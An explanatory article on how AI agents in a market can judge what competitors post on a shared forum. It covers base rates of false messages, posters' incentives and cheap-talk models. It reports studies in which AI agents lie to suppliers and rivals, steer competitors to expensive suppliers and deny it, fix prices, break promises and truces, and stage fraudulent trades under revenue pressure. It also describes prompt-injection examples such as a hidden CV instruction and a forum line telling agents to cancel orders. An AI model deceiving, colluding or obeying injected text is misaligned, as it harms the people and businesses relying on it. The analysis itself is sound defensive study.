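# How AI agents in a market should judge what competitors post on a shared forum

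## Shared forums in markets of AI agents, and what a reader has to decide

A shared forum is a message board where every participant in a market can post and read. When the participants are AI agents that trade against each other or compete for the same customers, the board carries useful news, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a coming price rise, but the agents posting it may have reasons to mislead. Any post may be true, mistaken, selective or deliberately deceptive. An agent loses money if it believes every post or none, so it needs a way to judge what its competitors write.

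The agents discussed here are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, run by programs that let them use tools to pursue a goal. Each works for one owner in a market. Some LLM agents already handle money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that read market data, decide how much to buy and place orders, sometimes with real funds. In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood announced that customers can connect their own agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

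Moltbook, a Reddit-style network that opened in late January 2026, admits only AI agents and gives them topic communities, votes and a karma score, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts there over nine days (*Agents in the Wild*, 2026). Moltbook's members are mostly personal assistants, coding agents and the like, not direct competitors, so researchers have learned about forums inside a market mainly from simulations.

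The agent that writes a post is the poster, and the agent that has to decide what to make of it is the reader.

### How a post reaches the reader

An LLM has no memory between calls, so the program that runs it has to put everything relevant into a single text, the prompt, each time. In the trading experiment by Galanis, the program rebuilt the prompt every round from the market's rules, the trader's private information and goal, all earlier trades and public comments, and the trader's portfolio, and ended it with a request for a trade. The trader therefore read its rivals' comments in the same text as its own goal.

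Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, give the general scheme. They split an agent into the LLM, a configuration *C* (its role and standing instructions), a memory *M* and a set of tools. At each step the environment hands the agent an observation *O*, and the agent draws an action *A* from its policy π, the rule that turns what it has in front of it into behaviour:

$$A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid O, M; C)$$

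Other agents' messages arrive inside *O*, so a post can affect the next action directly. If the agent writes the post into *M*, it can also affect actions long afterwards. Ren and colleagues illustrate this delay with a hypothetical example. On day 1, a trading agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock and stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is good. Because of this belief, it buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, when the headline is no longer recent.

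A program can insert forum posts into an agent's prompt, or the agent can fetch them itself. StockAgent, a market simulation from 2024, inserted other traders' posts right after the previous day's closing prices for two companies. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook agent's standing instructions to download the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interest it and follow any agent whose content it has upvoted repeatedly. Either way, the agent receives unverified tips in the same text as prices confirmed by the exchange.

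Some forums also choose which posts a reader sees. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a reader gets posts only from users who trade in similar industries, and a score *h* ranks them. For a post with *u* upvotes, a smaller number *d* of downvotes and an age of *T* days (never less than 0.1),

$$h = \frac{\log_{10}(u - d + 1)}{(T+1)^{1.8}}$$

A day-old post with 99 net upvotes scores about 0.57, while a two-hour-old post with 9 net upvotes scores about 0.84 and appears above it. A few early votes can therefore determine which posts the reader sees and judges.

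### Three forums in simulated competition

StockAgent is the oldest of the three and the closest to an ordinary bulletin board. In *When AI Meets Finance (StockAgent)*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 200 simulated investors trade two stocks, A (long listed) and B (new to the market). The investors ran on GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.0, both now far behind the frontier. At the end of each day, the program prompted every agent to post a short trading tip, which all the agents could read the next day. The tips were anonymous, so readers couldn't learn which posters had been right before.

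In one sample message from the paper's appendix, the writer recommends Company A after five years of decline because its new chief executive looks more energetic than the last and the shares are cheap. In another, the writer sees the same decline as a reason to sell A and buy B. Both writers add that they have chosen to buy the stock they praise, which is useful to know because a holder gains when others buy it too.

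To test the forum's effect, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the Gemini version for 30 rounds over ten days and removed one component at a time. Without the forum, agents traded both stocks less often and avoided large transactions. Stock B traded between 37.7 and 39.4, below the 40.29 to 44.16 that a cash-flow valuation gave on the first day. The researchers conclude that agents value a stock more conservatively when they can't discuss it.

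The price result deserves little weight. Two runs that kept the forum and removed something else ended with Stock B lower still, at 33.4 and 33.1. The thirty prices listed for Stock B without the forum also exactly match the thirty listed for the run without loans. Separate simulations are unlikely to agree that closely, so one of the columns probably shows another run's prices. The drop in trading without the forum is more plausible, but a higher volume of trades doesn't mean the agents traded better. Nobody checked whether the tips were true, and the agents were given no particular reason to lie.

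*Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting contest in which agents were allowed to deceive each other. Ten agents used news stories to forecast traffic, exchange rates, Bitcoin prices and Australian electricity demand. After each round, an agent learned its rank and its distance from the average and from the best, and from time to time the weakest dropped out. The agents then published their reasoning about which news matters and why. An agent could share this reasoning with everyone or only with chosen rivals, and could give it in full, leave parts out or invent it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues allowed deception deliberately because, in their view, investors who hide their strengths force each other to think harder. They also gave every agent a filter that tests borrowed reasoning on data before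 the agent adopts it.

The forum in Galanis's 2026 prediction market was a comment field beside the trading screen. Three agents took turns trading shares that paid 1 if a company's profits passed a million and 0 otherwise. In most versions, each agent privately knew the answer to one question, such as whether sales in country A had passed a million. In the easiest version, the shares paid out if at least two of the three answers were yes. If all three agents had posted their answers truthfully, everyone could have worked out what the shares were worth. But the comments were cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and come without proof. A trader who announces its private information early also gives away information it could have traded on, and the agents mostly kept theirs to themselves.

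Posters on a forum know things the reader does not, which makes their posts worth reading but also makes false ones hard to spot.

### What can be wrong with a post

An agent that runs a snack kiosk might read a post in which a rival kiosk claims that supplier S has stopped delivering. Acting on this post could be a mistake for at least four reasons, and they call for different defences.

The rival may be honestly mistaken. Perhaps it mistyped an address, its crates did not arrive, and it drew a conclusion about S. Agents make false statements even when no competitor stands to lose by them. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models on office tasks, and every model made at least one false claim. In the usual case, the system refused a change and the model told the customer that the change had gone through. Checking a second source helps against such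 errors, but looking for a motive does not.

The rival may instead know that S delivers and be lying so that the reader pays more elsewhere. The news site Futurism reports that in a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude "deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers" and denied it some simulated months later. Motive is the best clue in this case, because the lie makes sense only if someone gains from it.

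A true post can also mislead. Perhaps S did miss the rival's delivery on Monday but brought it on Tuesday, and the rival wrote only about Monday. The post would pass any check of what it states, but the reader also needs to know that the delivery came on Tuesday.

The last possibility is a disguised instruction. The rival adds a line telling all agents to cancel their open orders with S, and the reader's model carries it out as if its owner had asked. This is prompt injection, text written so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that this works because an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and enforces no boundary inside the prompt between instructions and data. In the article's example, a job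 applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Credibility, the probability that a post is true given who wrote it, why, and what else is known, matters little here because the reader may never have formed a view about S. The defence therefore has to limit what forum text can trigger, whether or not the reader believes it.

Injection is the most technical of the four and gets a lot of attention from security researchers, but it was rare on Moltbook. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 3.7% of the attacks they found as prompt injection and 31.9% as social engineering, which is manipulation by persuasion. An agent that could recognise every injected command would still have to deal with attempts to persuade it.

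### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far an agent relies on posts and how reliable they are. If a poster's reports about suppliers prove true seven times in ten, a reader that treats them as nearly certain shows over-trust, and one that treats them as worthless shows over-doubt. The match has to hold for each poster and each claim, because a reader that believes dishonest posters and doubts honest ones can still have the right amount of trust on average.

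Current models tend to trust too much in at least one setting. In the *Era by Eon* benchmark, misleading messages planted in the workplace chat program Slack fooled 16 of the 19 models, in 47 of 57 runs, and plants in shared documents were nearly as effective. The messages appeared to come from colleagues, whom an office assistant has good reason to believe, so competitors' posts may fool models less often. Agents also don't act on every falsehood they read. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which 69% of invented financial news items reached the trading agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade.

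A policy of believing every post fails because posting is free, and a rival whose false post succeeds has reason to write another. Such a post might make the reader pay for a needless change of supplier. The damage can also spread beyond one reader. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), hostile shared commentary raised pricing errors to five to seven times their baseline when LLM agents made up the whole market.

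An agent that ignores every post is protected from lies and injected commands, but it also misses useful warnings. This harm is easier to overlook because it never appears as a bad decision caused by a post. The agent learns that S has failed only when its own shelves are empty, days after its competitors read about it and reordered. A fixed discount doesn't help much either, since an agent that discounts every post by half trusts careful posters too little and dishonest ones too much. Both agents lack vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice by attending to the source's competence and motives.

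### The kiosk agent's choice

The kiosk example is similar to existing tests. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year and has to cope with adversarial suppliers and disrupted deliveries. According to Futurism, trusted suppliers can go out of business, so a claim that one has done so could be true. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several such businesses, typically four, at one location with the same customers and scores each on its own profit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyses 2,583 messages from the Arena, all of them private emails, since it has no channel for addressing everyone. On a shared forum, a false claim reaches every competitor at once, but any competitor that had a delivery from S this morning can contradict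 it in public.

Before reading the post, the kiosk agent estimates a 5% probability that S has stopped delivering. Switching to another supplier costs 40, whether or not S has stopped delivering. Staying with S costs nothing extra if S still delivers and 300 if it has stopped. The agent can also ask S, which costs 5.

| Choice | Cost if S still delivers | Cost if S has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with S | 0 | 300 |
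| Switch supplier | 40 | 40 |
| Ask S first | 5, plus the cost of the choice that follows | 5, plus the cost of the choice that follows |

The rival's post is the only thing that has changed since the agent settled on 5%. The agent has to decide how far the post should move that figure, and whether the new figure justifies spending 40, 5, or nothing.

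## Estimating how often competitors' messages are false

Before the kiosk agent can weigh its rival's post about supplier S, it needs a base rate, the share of posts of that kind that are false. Even a rough estimate is useful. Suppose the agent is inclined to believe the post and switch suppliers for 40. Asking S first costs 5 and saves the 40 whenever the post is false, so asking is worthwhile if more than one such post in eight (12.5%) is false. This calculation leaves out the agent's earlier estimate that S was very probably still delivering, which makes the post even more likely to be false.

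### The Vending-Bench Arena emails

The best measurement so far comes from private emails in Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated contest between vending businesses. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, published in August 2026 by researchers at MIT and Andon Labs, analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years of trading by 13 models. Each business started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and closed after ten days in a row without paying. The agents could see each other's prices and stock and send each other money and goods. They had instructions to run the business at a profit, with nothing for or against deception.

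The researchers called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation (pressure or misleading framing without a provably false statement), or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. They classified the emails in three stages:

1. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each email with the model names hidden and assigned it to a category.
2. The same model listed the email's checkable claims, and ordinary program code compared them with the simulator's log. If the log contradicted a claim, the email went into the false-claim group whatever the judge had first decided. The code ignored claims about current cash, because a balance changes during the day and an honest statement could look false.
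3. A separate judge read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, and looked for signs that it meant to mislead.

This process classified 325 emails, or 12.6%, as misaligned. About 65% of them were in the false-claim group, and about 21% proposed or hinted at collusion. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and 59 of the 79 individual businesses sent at least one.

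When the researchers repeated all three stages with other judges, the 12.6% total changed little, falling to 11.5% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The judges agreed less about individual emails. All three flagged 7.4% of them, and at least one flagged 16.6%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed a claim, so the code never checked it, and such omissions can only lower the estimate. One of the researchers also labelled 50 emails by hand, and the judge caught only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned. That percentage fits four out of seven, so it is very rough, but it also suggests that 12.6% is more likely too low than too high.

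### Which share a reader should use

The 12.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often competitors' statements are false, because it includes misaligned emails that can be truthful, such as invitations to fix prices. The false-claim group contained 211 emails, or 8.2% of the total, but that share is too low because two-thirds of the emails were greetings, questions, offers and the like, with no claim that the judge could extract. If nearly all of the 211 came from the 877 emails that did contain a factual claim, about 24% of those emails were false. About 30% of individual claims were false.

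The choice matters to the kiosk agent because asking S becomes worthwhile at 12.5%, and 8.2% is below that threshold while 24% is well above it. The agent is looking at a specific factual claim, so 24% is the relevant figure.

The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate largely because it proposed price-fixing, so the rates don't rank the models by honesty. Some models also sent very few emails, in one case only 21, which makes their rates less reliable. A model's provider is a poor guide to its rate, because the averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were 15.2%, 11.9% and 11.2%, while versions from the same provider differed far more.

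A model's behaviour can change sharply from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes September runs with newer models than those in the emails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had never lied in these simulations, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. An agent reading a forum may not know which model a competitor uses.

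### False claims and lies

Many of the false claims in the emails may have been mistakes. The main judge had reasoning summaries for 131 false-claim emails and found none in which the sender had clearly planned to mislead. The other two judges found four in 127 and five in 105. For other kinds of misaligned email, the main judge confirmed intent in 33 of 87 cases, mostly collusion. These are minimum counts, because a summary leaves out part of a model's reasoning. The main judge also found 69 emails that had passed as harmless although the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something.

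Of the false claims, 84.5% were about past payments (137 claims) or past transfers of goods (70), which suggests poor bookkeeping. A banking tool listed each agent's recent transactions, and for 73% of the false payment claims, the sender had checked that list within the previous simulated day. No tool kept a history of goods transfers, so agents relied on their own notes and memory for those.

Of 755 emails with a claim that the sender could check with a tool, only 20.5% were sent right after the sender checked at least one such claim. Checking didn't seem to help. Of the claims made right after a relevant check, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the type of claim and the model, this gap was small enough to be due to chance. It could also arise because agents check mostly when their affairs are already disorganized.

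Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's prompt at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Many of the false payment claims could be lies by this test, since the sender had recently seen the ledger, but almost none are if a lie requires stated intent. The evidence doesn't show which count is closer to the truth. The distinction doesn't matter for a base rate, because a false post harms the reader equally whether or not it was a lie.

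Promises need a separate rate, because they are neither true nor false when the agent makes them. The researchers followed 525 promises to send money or goods. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises in misaligned emails and only 31.5% of those in ordinary ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the senders of misaligned emails could act on what they wrote and were not simply confused. Only 58 of the promises were in misaligned emails, but all four models with enough promises to compare showed the same pattern. It is more useful for a reader to know that agents kept only about a third of all promises, and that an innocent-looking email was no sign that the goods would arrive. Agents also break truces with competitors. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11, GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.

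### What raises or lowers the rate

The researchers tested which circumstances went together with misaligned emails and expressed the results as odds ratios. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). An odds ratio *k* multiplies the odds, which gives a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

Misaligned replies were most clearly associated with the other side's conduct. When at least one of the last five emails from a counterparty had been misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12.6% rate to about 19%. The ratio was still 1.42 when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, so the association isn't just due to bad agents writing to each other. An agent that misleads its competitors should probably expect more misleading messages in return.

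Low stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by a factor of 1.58, though the effect was weaker with the other two judges. Almost all of the increase came from manipulation. For false claims alone, the odds ratio was 1.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A competitor that is low on stock may therefore press harder for a deal, but these results are not evidence that its factual claims are less accurate.

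The odds that an email was misaligned also fell over the simulated year, by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters in total. The researchers had expected a rise. Perhaps agents test their competitors early on and then settle into a routine. The bankruptcy of the worst offenders can't fully explain the decline, since it also appeared within individual businesses.

Capability, measured by a model's profit rank when it ran a business alone, had almost no correlation with its rate of misaligned emails (−0.07 across twelve models). Strong models didn't single out weak ones either. A falling revenue trend had no detectable effect, but only 196 emails had the data to test this. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to 2.45, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

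Pressure from an owner can lead an agent to misconduct. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, had six LLM agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain. When the agents were only trying to maximise profit, the researchers saw no misconduct, and the roaster they were evaluating never wrote to its rival. They then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 and told them they would lose the job if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running the evaluated roaster, proposed that the two swap 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram so that each could record a sale. When another copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the rival roaster, such trades went ahead in all three runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 never agreed to one. Adding one sentence to the prompt that forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

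Astra made these proposals openly, so they are little evidence of how often its factual claims are false. But they show that an owner's instructions can bring out misconduct in a model with a clean record elsewhere. Agents reading the forum can't normally see those instructions, which is a reason not to assume a competitor's messages are almost never false just because its model has behaved well in tests.

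### Claims about suppliers

None of the email figures directly covers the post the kiosk agent is reading. The code checked what senders wrote about their own identity, prices, stock and past actions. It had no category for claims about an outside supplier, so a false report that S had stopped delivering would normally have been missed unless the email contradicted itself.

Even so, Andon Labs has seen agents mislead others about suppliers. The Claude agent that directed rivals to expensive suppliers also took advantage of desperate competitors by selling them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup, Futurism reports. Under the email study's rules, directing rivals to expensive suppliers counts as manipulation if the message makes no provably false claim, so it would not add to the 8.2%.

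Some claims in the September runs were made up. Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that the price was $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list, with a separate figure for each drink and snack. Precise figures are therefore not evidence that a claim is true. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in these two cases, but Andon Labs found that xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well. These cases show that agents make up facts about supply, but they don't show how often.

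### Counts from Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* (2026) measured how many posts were harmful, though not how many were false, on Moltbook, the public network for AI agents. Researchers at 10a Labs used an LLM to classify 228,684 posts from the network's first seventeen days. It judged 18.3% harmful: 12.9% manipulative, 3.7% toxic, 1.5% malicious (scams, theft of login details and destructive commands) and 0.2% with no specific label. The researchers reviewed about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the LLM most often about manipulation, and they warn that it may have flagged too many posts as manipulative. The malicious share is more reliable because a security expert also reviewed the posts in that category.

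Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched nine days of posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances. They report this as about 4% of all content, though their totals work out closer to 3.3%. Most were attempts at what they call API injection. Social engineering made up roughly 1% of everything agents wrote, and prompt injection a little over 0.1%.

The gap between 18.3% and 4% mostly reflects what the two teams counted. 10a Labs looked only at posts and included insults and a broad class of manipulative rhetoric. Zhang, Mei and colleagues also counted comments, which outnumbered posts by more than two to one, and they searched for set patterns, which misses attacks in unusual wording. The period matters too, because the attack rate in their data reached 20% on the second day before settling near 4%. Neither team checked whether ordinary factual statements were true,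 so both studies would count a polite post with a wrong price as harmless, and a post counted as toxic may be accurate. The email researchers could measure falsehood only because the simulator had logged what happened.

Harmful posts also drew more attention. Attack posts had an average score of 309, against 51 for other posts, and 8.0 comments against 3.8. The scores probably overstate the difference in attention. The four highest-scoring posts on the network, all social engineering, had between 585,886 and 730,718 points. These four would make up more than half of the attacks' total score even if all 15,915 attacks had been posts. Some votes may also be duplicates, since the top score is about 27 times the number of agents in the data and one Moltbook post contained working code for casting many votes at once. The difference in comments is more believable. On either measure, an agent has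 no reason to lower its base rate for a popular post.

### From private emails to a public forum

The habit of asserting things without checking should carry over to a forum, because it appeared across many models and doesn't obviously depend on who will read the message. An agent that misremembers its own payments in an email will probably misremember them in a post too.

Forum posts will contain a different mix of claims, however. Many of the false claims in the emails were about dealings between agents, such as whether one had paid another. Posts are more likely to be about matters of general interest, such as suppliers, prices and demand, and nobody has measured how often agents' claims about these are false. The sender's relationship with the reader also differs, since an email often goes to a competitor the sender hopes to trade with. A post's wider audience could make deception more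 tempting, unless other agents expose it.

Agents on Moltbook sometimes correct posts publicly, but far from reliably. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes agents that recognised a scheme to steal cryptocurrency and warned others in the comments. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 7.5% of responses to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17.0% treated it as an interesting philosophical question. A lack of objections is therefore only weak evidence that a post is true. Direct competitors, with money at stake, might object more often.

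The effect of the other side's conduct may not carry over to a forum, since a post has no single recipient to repay. A forum's base rate of false messages is also easier to distort. 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute. An agent that estimates the rate itself should therefore count a repeated claim once, however many accounts post it.

### Choosing a starting rate

The agent should first pick out the factual claim in the post, because opinions and instructions have no rate of falsehood. It should then choose a starting rate for that type of claim. The figures below are rounded judgements based on the evidence above, and there is much less evidence for the last two.

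| Type of claim | Chance that it is false or fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The poster's own past payments, deliveries or other actions | 30% | Rate for individual claims in the Arena emails, where most false claims were of this type |
| A promise to send money or goods | 65% | Agents kept about a third of such promises |
| The poster's current prices or stock | 15% | Few of the false claims in the emails were of this type, and competitors can often look for themselves |
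| A supplier, customers or the wider market | 25%, and also 10% and 40% | No direct measurement; about 24% of emails with a factual claim were false |

The agent then adjusts the figure for the poster's situation:

- If the reader's own side has recently misled this poster, it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A rate of 25% becomes 33%.
- If the market has only just opened, it stays at the starting rate or goes somewhat above it, and it lowers the rate gradually over the following months.
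- If it learns that the poster has to meet a hard target or lose its job, it raises the rate, although no study gives a factor for this.
- It makes no change for low stock, falling revenue or a more capable model. Low stock is still a reason to look out for pressure and bad terms.

Once the agent has checked a reasonable number of posts on its own forum, it should rely on the share it found to be false instead of figures borrowed from elsewhere.

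The kiosk agent has not misled this rival, and the market has been open for a few months, so it starts with a 25% estimate that the rival's claim about a supplier is false. At that rate, asking S is worth the 5. The case for asking is stronger at 40%, while at 10%, with no other evidence, the agent would do better to switch without asking.

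## Working out what the poster gains from being believed

The 25% estimate for the rival's claim about supplier S applies to an average competitor, but some competitors have more to gain from a false post than others. To estimate a poster's incentive, an agent can list what the poster would earn if readers acted on the post, then ask whether the poster would have written the same thing if the claim were false.

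Suppose the rival kiosk sells to the same customers. If S still delivers but the reader switches away from it, the reader's costs rise by 40, the reader has to raise its prices, and the rival gains sales worth 15. If S has failed, an unwarned reader runs out of stock and the rival earns 60 from the reader's customers, which it would lose by posting a true warning.

| | Effect of a switch on the rival | Effect of a switch on the reader |
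|---|---|---|
| S has failed | Loses 60 | Saves 260 |
| S still delivers | Gains 15 | Loses 40 |

A rival that cares only about its own profit would therefore keep a true warning to itself and post a false one. The reader should then raise its suspicion, which is its estimate of how likely the poster is to want to mislead it. If the rival were across town and served different customers, both of its entries would be close to zero and the same post would be easier to believe.

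The calculation covers lies but not mistakes, and many of the false claims in the Vending-Bench Arena emails looked like poor bookkeeping. The 25% figure also came from competitors, so it already includes their usual motives. The agent should raise it only if this poster has an unusually strong reason to mislead. Here the poster would lose 60 by posting a true warning, which is a strong enough reason for the kiosk agent to move towards 40%, the upper end of its range.

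### When rivals want the same thing

Competitors sometimes gain from telling each other the truth. Suppose supplier S offers 10% off any joint order of at least 100 crates, which normally cost 10 each. The rival needs 60 crates and the reader needs 40, so the rival posts an invitation to order together. If the offer is real, the rival saves 60 and the reader saves 40. If the rival made it up, S charges both of them the full price and the rival has wasted its time. The rival has no reason to post the invitation unless the discount exists, so the reader can largely believe it.

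The reader and the rival both want the discount, but their interests may conflict elsewhere in the deal. If the reader pays S for the whole order, the rival gains by not paying its share. Agents in the Arena kept only about a third of their promises to send money or goods, so each kiosk should pay S directly. Two sellers also share an interest in higher prices, so a proposal to fix prices may be sincere and still be illegal.

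A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a firm learns nothing when a job applicant claims to be a good employee, because every applicant claims this, whereas people whose interests are completely aligned can communicate freely. Most posts on a market forum fall somewhere between these two cases.

### How much a biased poster can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a well-informed sender can convey when its interests differ from the receiver's. In the standard example, the truth *m* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The poster knows *m*, and the reader chooses an action *y* after seeing the post. Their payoffs are

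$$U_{\text{reader}} = -(y-m)^2, \qquad U_{\text{poster}} = -(y-m-b)^2$$

The reader wants *y* to equal *m*, and the poster wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is the poster's bias. On a forum, *m* might be the severity of a wholesaler's shortage, which the poster wants others to overestimate slightly so that they order elsewhere.

With any bias, exact figures stop being believable. If the reader took them literally, a poster with a bias of 0.05 would add 0.05 to each. A reader that knew this would subtract 0.05, so the poster would add more, and so on. A rougher report can remain honest. The poster reveals only which interval *m* lies in, and the reader acts on the midpoint of that interval. For this to work, a poster whose *m* is exactly at a cut-off *a*ᵢ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its preferred action has to lie halfway between their midpoints:

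$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$a_{i+1}-a_i = (a_i-a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.05, three intervals have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. These add up to 1, so *x* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth interval doesn't fit, because the added lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 alone would come to 1.2.

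The poster can then call the shortage mild, moderate or severe, and the reader acts on 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Exaggerating by one step would leave the poster worse off. If the true value is 0.10, the poster wants the reader to act on 0.15. Saying "moderate" instead of "mild" would lead the reader to act on 0.30, which is further from 0.15 than 0.07 is.

| Bias | Messages the reader can tell apart | Cut-offs | Reduction in the reader's average squared error |
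|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, the length of the whole range, so readers learn nothing from the posts.

The intervals differ in length, which is the most useful part of this result for a reader. "Mild" narrows the shortage to between 0 and 0.133, while "severe" covers more than half the range. A claim that goes against the poster's interest is therefore more informative than one that serves it. An exact figure from a rival that gains from being believed, such as "stocks are down 62%", is best read as a rough category.

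Distrust can persist even when interests are close. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum, including one. With only one interval, nobody believes the posts, so nobody has a reason to write informative ones. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the truth, both sides would do better with the largest possible number of intervals. Agents on a forum that nobody believes may therefore be worse off than they need to be.

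The model assumes that the reader knows the poster's bias, but on a real forum the reader can only estimate it. The model also requires a claim that comes in degrees. The rival's post about S is close to yes or no, so the table of gains is more useful there. The rival might also attach a delivery record that anyone can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of models for such cases, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie, so the reader has to ask what the record leaves out.

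A poster may also care about being believed next time. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. That person may eventually benefit from using this reputation to deceive. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends the idea to financial markets. Advisers in this model have imperfect information, so the public can't easily tell a lie from an honest error, and a dishonest adviser can mislead the market repeatedly.

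In the simplest version, a poster who lies gains *G* now and, with probability *p*, is exposed and loses credibility worth *V*. The poster gains from lying if *G* > *pV*. Accurate posts about small matters are therefore weak evidence of honesty when a much larger *G* is at stake.

### What trading agents do with private information

Galanis uses a prediction market to test how competing LLM agents handle cheap talk. An automated market maker sets the price of the shares, and a trader that cares only about the current round does best by trading until the price equals the probability it assigns to the shares paying out. The three traders' combined profit depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome, so with those fixed, anything one trader gains by being the first to use information comes from the others.

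Galanis used four information structures. The last two columns of the table show how many markets ended within 0.1 of the shares' true value, first for the four most capable teams in the January 2026 experiment and then for frontier models tested that April.

| Structure | Answers each trader knows | Shares pay if | True answers | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 66.0% | 80.6% |
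| Medium | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | The other two | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In theory, comments should add nothing because trades already reveal what traders know. In the hard structure, a first trader whose answer is yes moves the price to 0.25, and one whose answer is no moves it to 0. Anyone who sees 0.25 can work out that the answer was yes, so a comment would only repeat it. Galanis uses a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky to show that, if the traders are rational, the price should reach the true value in every equilibrium in all four structures.

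Comments made no detectable difference to accuracy in the 1,772 markets of the first January wave, although agents traded somewhat more when they could comment. The experiment was large enough to detect an average change of 0.83 in an error measure that averaged 5.18, so a large overall benefit is unlikely.

But the theory probably doesn't explain this result. The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.5 in the very hard structure, no better than a coin toss, and only 0.73 in the hard structure. Comments could therefore have added a lot of information, so either the agents revealed too little or their readers made poor use of what they revealed.

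The comments point to the first explanation. Galanis reports that agents hoarded information in 99% of markets, where hoarding means that their private notes were longer on average than their public comments (83.5 words against 40 overall). This is a crude measure, since a short comment can still contain the one fact that matters. A better one uses an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify each comment as revealing the trader's private answer, withholding it or stating the opposite.

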